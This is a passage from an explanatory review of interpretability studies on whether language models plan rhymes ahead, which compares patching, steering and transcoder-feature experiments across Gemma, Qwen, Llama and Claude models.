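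We would expect this if attention heads copy the rhyme to the line break at about that depth. A patch at the last word changes what the heads copy only if it comes before they copy it. At the line break, an early patch has no effect because the heads later add the original rhyme to the patched vector, whereas a patch at layer 33 replaces a vector that already contains the copied rhyme. This sequence would also explain how the two figures for Gemma-3-27B in the table can add up to more than 100%, since patching the last word at every layer changes the line break too, through the same heads.

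Ma and Rui looked for these heads among those that put the most weight on the last word from the line break. Three heads, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, gave it at least 95% of their attention. To isolate the route through such heads, they used path patching, which has two stages:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the vector at the last word replaced by the one from "fear", and save what each chosen head writes at the line break.
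2. Run the unchanged "fright" prompt and insert those saved head outputs at the line break.

With the top five heads, 57% of lines switched to the new rhyme. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector at layer 33, though Ma and Rui acknowledge that the interval around the 90% extends past 100%. Random sets of heads gave 0%, as did patching the MLPs' outputs at the line break. Sets of five to nine heads gave between 44% and 57%, but a set of 15 gave only 32%, a decline Ma and Rui don't explain.

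### Five pairs of words

All the patching results come from five pairs: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. Ma and Rui drew 20 lines per pair for each patch, which gives 100 lines but only five independent cases. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. They calculated the 48–78% interval by resampling whole pairs, which is the right approach but still tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only five pairs.

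A second experiment used steering vectors for ten rhyme families, with 100 prompts per family. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of lines, while in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had no clear effect. This experiment covers more rhymes than the patching did, so it is better evidence that the shift in Gemma-3-27B is general and not specific to five pairs. However, the vectors were multiplied by 1.5, so the edits were stronger than the natural difference between two rhymes.

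Ma and Rui ran two controls at the last word to test whether any large disturbance there would switch the rhyme. They replaced the vector with zeros in one and with a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather in the other. Both left the rate of new rhymes near zero, while real patches on the pair "fright" and "fear" reached peaks of 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. They didn't run these controls at the line break. Doing so would be useful, but a disturbance there seems unlikely to produce a specific new rhyme by accident, and the random sets of heads produced none.

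The five pairs can't show which sounds move to the line break, because the words in each pair differ in both the vowel and what follows it, as with "doom" (/um/) and "dread" (/ɛd/). Pairs that differ only in the vowel, such as "bread" and "bride", or only in the final consonant, such as "bride" and "bright", could show whether the five heads carry the vowel and consonant together. If Gemma-3-27B has separate features like those in Qwen-3, different heads might carry different sounds.

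### Features for single words in two smaller models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for rhyme features in Gemma 2 2B and the base version of Llama 3.2 1B using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each add to the output of several layers. "Prolepsis" in the title means that a model commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it.

Jacopin compared each feature's output vector with every token's embedding and kept the features whose closest match was an English word. This left 287 features in Gemma and 79 in Llama. Grouping the matched words by their final sounds, as listed in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, gave 35 rhyme groups in Gemma (98 words) and 12 in Llama (28 words). One Gemma group contains separate features for "found", "round", "around" and "ground".

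Each of Jacopin's features points to one word. Jacopin concludes that the features cluster by phonetic ending and not by meaning, but the clusters come from using the dictionary to group those words by sound. Almost any list of a hundred common English words would contain many that rhyme. In contrast, a single one of Hanna and Ameisen's features responds to many tokens that share a sound. One could test whether the smaller models group rhyming words themselves by strengthening the feature for "found" and checking whether "ground" also becomes more likely.

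To see where the features act, Jacopin gave Gemma a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose last line stops just before its final word, then edited one token position at a time. Each edit subtracted the features for words ending in *-out* and added the feature for "around". Editing the final position raised the probability of "around" to 46%, while editing any earlier position, including the line breaks, left it near 0.000005%. In Llama, a similar edit raised the probability of "that" to 78%.

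The model predicts the missing word at the final position, so adding the direction for "around" there boosts that word almost directly. The effect is little evidence of where the model keeps the rhyme. The original version of Jacopin's paper presented the result as a replication of the Claude finding, but the corrected version of July 2026 states that the line break had no causal effect in these models.

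A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), repeated the edit with ten random features per model. At the final position, all ten in Gemma and nine in Llama also boosted the token they point to most strongly, though far less than the rhyme features did. It also found that the rhyme features were inactive at the final position before the edit, so the edit had pushed the model along directions it wasn't using there.

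The other studies also make two broader claims in the prolepsis paper look doubtful. Jacopin tried six methods that did not choose transcoder features in this way, including activation patching, and none made the target rhyme the model's top prediction. But Ma and Rui changed rhymes by patching, and Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed them with steering vectors in many models in *What's the plan?*. The patched position probably matters, since Jacopin patched the final token of the prompt and Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line.

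Jacopin also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to hold a rhyme, because Llama 3.2 1B has 16 and rhymed unreliably. In Ma and Rui's experiment, a Llama-3 model of the same size followed the patched rhyme in 59% of lines. The two experiments may differ in prompts or training, but 16 layers seem to be enough at least some of the time.

### Rhyme information that the model doesn't use

Jacopin wrote pairs of poems for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. The vectors at the following line break differed between the two poems, with cosine similarities as low as 0.925, so they contained some information about which word had ended the line. Jacopin then replaced the line-break vector at every layer with the one from the other poem and let the model write the fourth line. The rhyme changed to the other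 poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance.

This test needs no transcoder, so a poor choice of features can't explain the result. But Gemma 2 2B gave the expected rhyme in only 28% of unpatched lines, and Jacopin doesn't report patching the last word of the third line. If that patch had switched many rhymes, it would be clearer that the problem is intervening at the line break and not just that the model rhymes poorly.

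Ma and Rui's results don't have this gap. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyme, a patch at the last word usually changed it, and a patch at the line break almost never did. So a probe can decode a sound at a position where the model doesn't use it to rhyme. At the line break, attention heads may collect information about the preceding words by default, or to help predict the first word of the next line.

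It is harder to show that the model could never use the copy at the line break. A patch there leaves the last word in place with its original sound, and the model may use that sound when the two positions disagree. The redundant heads in Llama-3.2-1B posed the same problem. Blocking attention to the last word while the model writes the second line would remove the competing source. If a patch at the line break then changed the rhyme, the copy there would be a backup; otherwise, the model would have no way of using it.

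## Does changing the rhyme sound change the words that lead up to it?

Editing a model's internal representations at the end of a couplet's first line can make it end the second line on a different rhyme. The earlier words in the second line may or may not change to suit the new rhyme. The model could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then choose a last word that fits, or it could choose earlier words to lead up to a planned rhyme word, such as "in the" before "night".

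Researchers distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a particular later word or rhyme, from backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words before the rhyme. Changing the rhyme does change the earlier words, at least in larger models, but two studies from 2026 disagree about whether the changed words make the new rhyme more likely.

### A rabbit, a habit and the colour green

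The best-known evidence for backward planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most probable continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Anthropic's researchers broke down the model's computation with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit", both activated by features for the ending of "grab it". They had expected the model to improvise, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

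The researchers then changed these features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model ended its line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with the previous line.

The words before the ending changed too. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" in the original line partly to the "rabbit" features, which activated features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the comparison disappeared.

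Researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" separately into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Lines of verse rarely end in either word, so this is strong evidence of forward planning. It is weaker evidence of backward planning because the 70% figure measures only the last word. Some of the edited lines lead up to the new word well ("Upon the meadow's verdant green"), while others just attach it ("who tried to be helpful and green").

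Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. The researchers also say they chose case studies where the method succeeded, and they estimate that it gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Editing a word and editing a sound

Neither edit to the carrot couplet changed only the sound of the ending. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the last word to "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it". Adding "green" changed both the word and the sound. Lindsey and colleagues also swapped rhyme features, but they describe the effect of those swaps on the last word, not on the words before it.

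This matters because a word has a meaning as well as a sound. A feature for "rabbit" could make the model write about rabbits, so the line would contain words that fit "rabbit" even if that word wasn't the planned ending. In one case, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare". The line ends with a similar animal instead of "rabbit", so the feature must have influenced the topic. A rhyme such as *-ight* has no topic, so changing only the rhyme is a better test of whether sound shapes the rest of the line.

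Edits to single words also seem to work less well in smaller models. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues gave two Gemma models a first line ending in "tight" and tried to make the next line end with "light" rather than "night", or the reverse. Both words rhyme with "tight", so the edit had to change the word without changing the rhyme. It shifted the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than when the same method targeted a whole rhyme family. They suggest that planning for a specific word may need a larger model.

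### Steering towards a rhyme family

For their main experiment, Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To steer from *-ing* to *-ight*, for example, they would compute

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar x_{\text{-ight}} - \bar x_{\text{-ing}}\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation over a family's 85 lines, at one layer and one token. The factor of 1.5 gave more consistent results than the plain difference. They then added $s$ to the model's running vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line normally.

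The researchers tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Most came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model further trained to follow requests. For each of 20 pairs of rhyme families, the researchers sampled a second line 50 times for each of the 20 test lines and counted how many ended in the new rhyme. In nearly all models, steered lines reached the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines reached the original one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

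Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The result for Gemma3 27B agrees with the patching results for that model.

None of the 20 pairs changes only the vowel. Two (*-ing* with *-ip*, and *-it* with *-ing*) change only the final consonant, and the others change the vowel and usually what follows it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of changing the whole rhyme, but not whether a vowel swap like the one from /i/ to /ɛ/ in "leet" would affect the earlier words of a line.

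### From "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light"

One test couplet begins "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma2 9B continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Both lines begin with "Soaring above" and differ from the next word on. There, the unsteered model scored "where" 14.5 higher than "bathed", which makes "where" about two million times as probable ($e^{14.5}$). With steering at the line break, "bathed" scored 3.4 higher than "where", which makes it about 30 times as probable.

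"Bathed" doesn't rhyme with "light" or share its vowel, so the steering can't have made it more likely just because of its sound. But it begins a stock phrase that ends in "light", as we would expect if the model were planning backward from the rhyme and selected a word four places earlier because it leads there.

However, not every changed word leads towards the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma3 27B from *-ee* to *-ight* in another couplet, the most probable word after "Now" changed from "it" to "all". The probabilities with and without steering were still quite similar at that point, and "all" doesn't obviously prepare for "night" or "light". Counting every changed word as preparation would therefore overstate how much a model prepares for its rhyme.

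### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues looked for the components through which the new rhyme affects these earlier words. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads, head 3 of layer 30 and head 15 of layer 31, that read from the direction of the steering vector. They patched the heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one, at the position where the steered and unsteered lines diverge.

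The table gives the lead, in score, of the first word of the steered continuation over the first word of the original one.

| First line ends in | Original and steered continuation | No steering | Two heads patched | Full steering | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick / sun and rain | −2.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 89% |
| pain | in vain / quite sick | −3.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy will sing / bathed in golden light | −14.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 93% |
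| height | day and the night / the ages they sing | −4.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 66% |

The last column divides the change caused by the two heads by the change caused by full steering. For "wing", that is $(2.06 + 14.5)/(3.39 + 14.5)$, or 93%. The two heads alone put the steered word ahead in the first three couplets, but in the fourth it stayed behind by a smaller margin.

Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they make a substantial difference only at some positions, usually towards the end. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the copied information into particular words, such as "sun" leading up to "rain".

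These heads affect earlier words that don't rhyme but make a rhyme easier to reach, whereas the phoneme mover head in Llama-3.2-1B helps produce the rhyming word itself. However, the evidence covers four couplets, and Maar and colleagues picked positions where steering had changed the predictions a lot. It shows how steering can affect earlier words in this model, but not how often it does.

### Guessing the last word without the first line

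If a model chooses its words to suit the coming rhyme, those words alone should make the rhyme easier to guess. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing a couplet's first line and final word, then letting the model supply the missing word. For example, they kept only "And stood for years, enduring every" from a couplet on "brick". They counted how often the new word belonged to the original rhyme family, which is *-ick* in this example. They call this test regeneration.

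Some rhymes would turn up by chance because words such as "night" and "day" often end lines of verse. Averaging how often the regenerated words fell into each of the other rhyme families gives an estimate of this chance level. The regenerated words fell into the original family more often than this in all 23 models.

For steered lines, Maar and colleagues counted how often the last word belonged to the rhyme family they had steered towards. Steering was off when the model supplied that word, so only the earlier words of the second line could point to the new rhyme. Regeneration rates were close to those for ordinary lines. They conclude that steering changes the earlier words as well as the last one.

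A model could pass this test without choosing any earlier word for its sound, for at least two reasons.

An effect of topic can look like an effect of rhyme. The second line usually stays on the subject of the first, so a first line about a bird's wing already makes "sing" more likely. Steering towards another rhyme family only partly avoids this problem. If the training lines for *-ight* often mention stars and darkness, their average activation will contain some of that topic, and so will the steering vector. Maar and colleagues reduced the risk by replacing the lines for some families where too many lines ended with the same word.

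They also steered Gemma2 9B with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into sparse features much as a transcoder does for an MLP. They used one feature that tends to fire on words that rhyme with "night" and another that tends to fire on words that rhyme with "deep". After a first line ending in "weep", steering with the difference between the two features produced the *-ight* rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. A feature that responds to many rhyming words is less likely to encode a particular topic than an average over complete lines. But they tested only one couplet, and the count covers only the last word of each line, so it doesn't show whether the earlier words changed.

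The second reason is that the model controls where its line ends. Suppose a model doesn't prepare for a rhyme but ends the line as soon as a rhyming word fits. If an *-ick* word has a 1% chance of fitting at nine positions out of ten and a 20% chance at the tenth, its average chance is 2.9%. But if the model ends its lines only at the 20% positions, regeneration will produce an *-ick* word 20% of the time, even though the rhyme didn't affect any earlier word. The chance baseline doesn't correct for this, because the model didn't end its lines at positions that suited the other rhyme families.

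The stopping effect could explain some of the regeneration results, especially in small models, where there is less other evidence that the earlier words change in a useful way. How much it contributes is unknown. It can't explain the switch from "where" to "bathed", because that switch happened in the middle of the line.

### Changed words that did not clearly help

Hanna and Ameisen ran a different backward test on Qwen-3 models. They replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, as in their experiment on the rhyme itself. They first checked whether this changed the words leading up to the rhyme in the second line, by counting how many tokens the original and edited versions of that line shared before they first differed in each couplet.

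Two versions of a line can also differ because of random sampling. The baseline for this is the difference between the model's most probable line and lines sampled at temperature 1, where each word is drawn in proportion to its probability. The edit made the lines diverge earlier than sampling did in the 8B and 14B models, but it had no more effect than sampling in the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

To test whether the changed words helped set up the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the edited line. They then had the model complete each one with the edit still active at the end of the first line. If the changed words had helped, the model should have produced the new rhyme more often after the edited line, but it did so about equally often after either. The larger models produced it slightly more often after the edited line, but Hanna and Ameisen consider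 the results mostly negative.

They also switched the edit off and found that the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original line and nearly 60% of the time after the edited one. The drop could mean that the edited words led away from the old rhyme, but any other line might also have lowered the figure, because the test again used only couplets that already rhymed. A fairer test would compare the edited line with a new, unedited line sampled for the same couplet.

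The main comparison may also miss real preparation for the new rhyme. The edit was strong and still active when the model chose the last word, so in couplets where the edit works, the model might produce the new rhyme after almost any line. If the edit fails, it probably didn't change the earlier words usefully either. The two lines could then score alike even if some of the changed words did make the rhyme easier.

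So the result is stronger evidence against a large benefit from the changed words than against a small one. It is also consistent with the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, where the rhyme has little influence until about halfway through the second line. A model that retrieves the rhyme that late can adjust only the few remaining words to lead up to it.

### Steering towards "night" in a children's story

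In some of the couplets, Qwen-3 did prepare for a word shortly before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen found a few circuits in which a feature for one specific word, such as "night", was already active while the model was writing "in the". They suspected that such features help the model set up a short phrase, and tested this in prose, where no rhyme interferes.

They took 100 story openings of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each model, they steered towards the ten words with the most such features, multiplying the features' activity by 3, 5 or 7. A success had to meet three conditions:

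1. The continuation contains the target word.
2. The text is coherent up to that word.
3. The words before it have changed to suit it.

A program checked the first condition. Claude judged the second, and its judgments agreed with human ratings on 80% of a sample of 100. Hanna and Ameisen judged the third by hand, on samples of continuations that had met the first two.

In one story, a girl saw a cat "and started to follow it". Strengthening the "night" features changed this to "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" often produced phrases such as "recurring dream". The "dream" example is better evidence that steering changes the words before the rhyme, because "recurring" can precede far fewer nouns than "in the" can.

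Larger models were more likely to produce the target word and to adapt the words before it. But only about 10% of Qwen-3 14B's continuations met all three conditions. Some failed because the steering was too strong, which made the model force the word in or repeat it. The 10% figure therefore depends partly on how well the edit works, and doesn't show how often the model plans without the edit.

The experiment also tests words rather than sounds. A feature that makes "recurring dream" more likely could encode a common phrase and have no connection to what "dream" rhymes with. Such a feature could still be relevant to verse, because a model could pick a word by its sound and then use a stock phrase to lead up to it. That would explain both "bathed in a golden light" and "in the night".

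### Why one study calls planning universal and the other finds little

Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models plan forward but not backward when they complete couplets. They disagree partly because they counted different things as evidence of planning.

Maar and colleagues define backward planning as using a planning representation to generate the words before the goal. They call planning "successful" only when those words also make the goal more likely. Hanna and Ameisen include this second requirement in their definition of backward planning. The earlier words must "license" the planned word, meaning that they prepare a place where it fits. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", writing "is" isn't backward planning even if the model already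 represents "Austin" at the word "Texas", because any capital would need the same verb.

The shortened overlap between original and edited lines in Qwen-3 8B and 14B counts as backward planning under the looser definition. The two studies therefore agree that editing the rhyme can change the words before it, but they differ on whether those words help set up the rhyme.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
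|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 from four families, 1B to 32B | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B |
| Edit | difference between average activations | old rhyme features replaced with new ones |
| When the model supplies the last word | first line removed, steering off | first line present, edit on |
| Compared with | how often other rhyme families appear | the line written without the edit |
| Result | above chance in every model | no clear advantage |

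Both studies include Qwen3 8B and 14B, so the choice of models can't fully explain their different results. The studies differ more in the comparisons they make. Without the first line, a few helpful words can make an otherwise rare rhyme noticeably more likely. If they raised its probability from 2% to 6%, to use invented numbers, that would triple the rate and easily pass the regeneration test. The same gain of four percentage points would be hard to notice in Hanna and Ameisen's test, where the edit alone produces the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets.

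So small amounts of preparation could explain both sets of results. The claims would conflict directly only if Maar and colleagues meant that Qwen3's earlier words strongly favour the rhyme, or if Hanna and Ameisen meant that those words don't favour it at all, and neither group quite claims this. Hanna and Ameisen find "a lack of strong backward planning", and Maar and colleagues also report weaker planning in smaller models. "Universal" is still a strong word for a result that rests on beating chance, particularly when a model can do that by choosing where to stop.

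The claim of universality is also based on a second task. Maar and colleagues steered models from one answer to another, such as from "eye" to "heart", before the model had written "a" or "an". In all 23 models, this shifted the balance between "an" and "a" in the expected direction. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". These results are compatible, because the balance can shift in a model that still gets most "an" cases wrong.

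Hanna and Ameisen offer a reason backward planning might develop late. During ordinary training, the text supplies every earlier word, so a model never has to finish a line that its own poor choices have made awkward. They suggest that training on a model's own output, as in some reinforcement learning, could create more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but the tuned models also rhymed better, and all the scores rise with rhyming ability. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", so further training doesn't always help.

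Jacopin injected word features into models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. This almost always affected the next token, but it had no effect six words later, and injecting the features at the line break had no effect either. Jacopin concludes that these models choose the rhyme only when they produce it, and suggests that planning begins at some size between 2.6 billion parameters and that of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

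Yet Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word of the first line, even in models as small as 1B parameters. The two findings are compatible if a small model retains the first line's sound but doesn't select a rhyming word until the end of the second line. Changing the sound would then change the rhyme, but a word inserted at the line break would have no effect by then.
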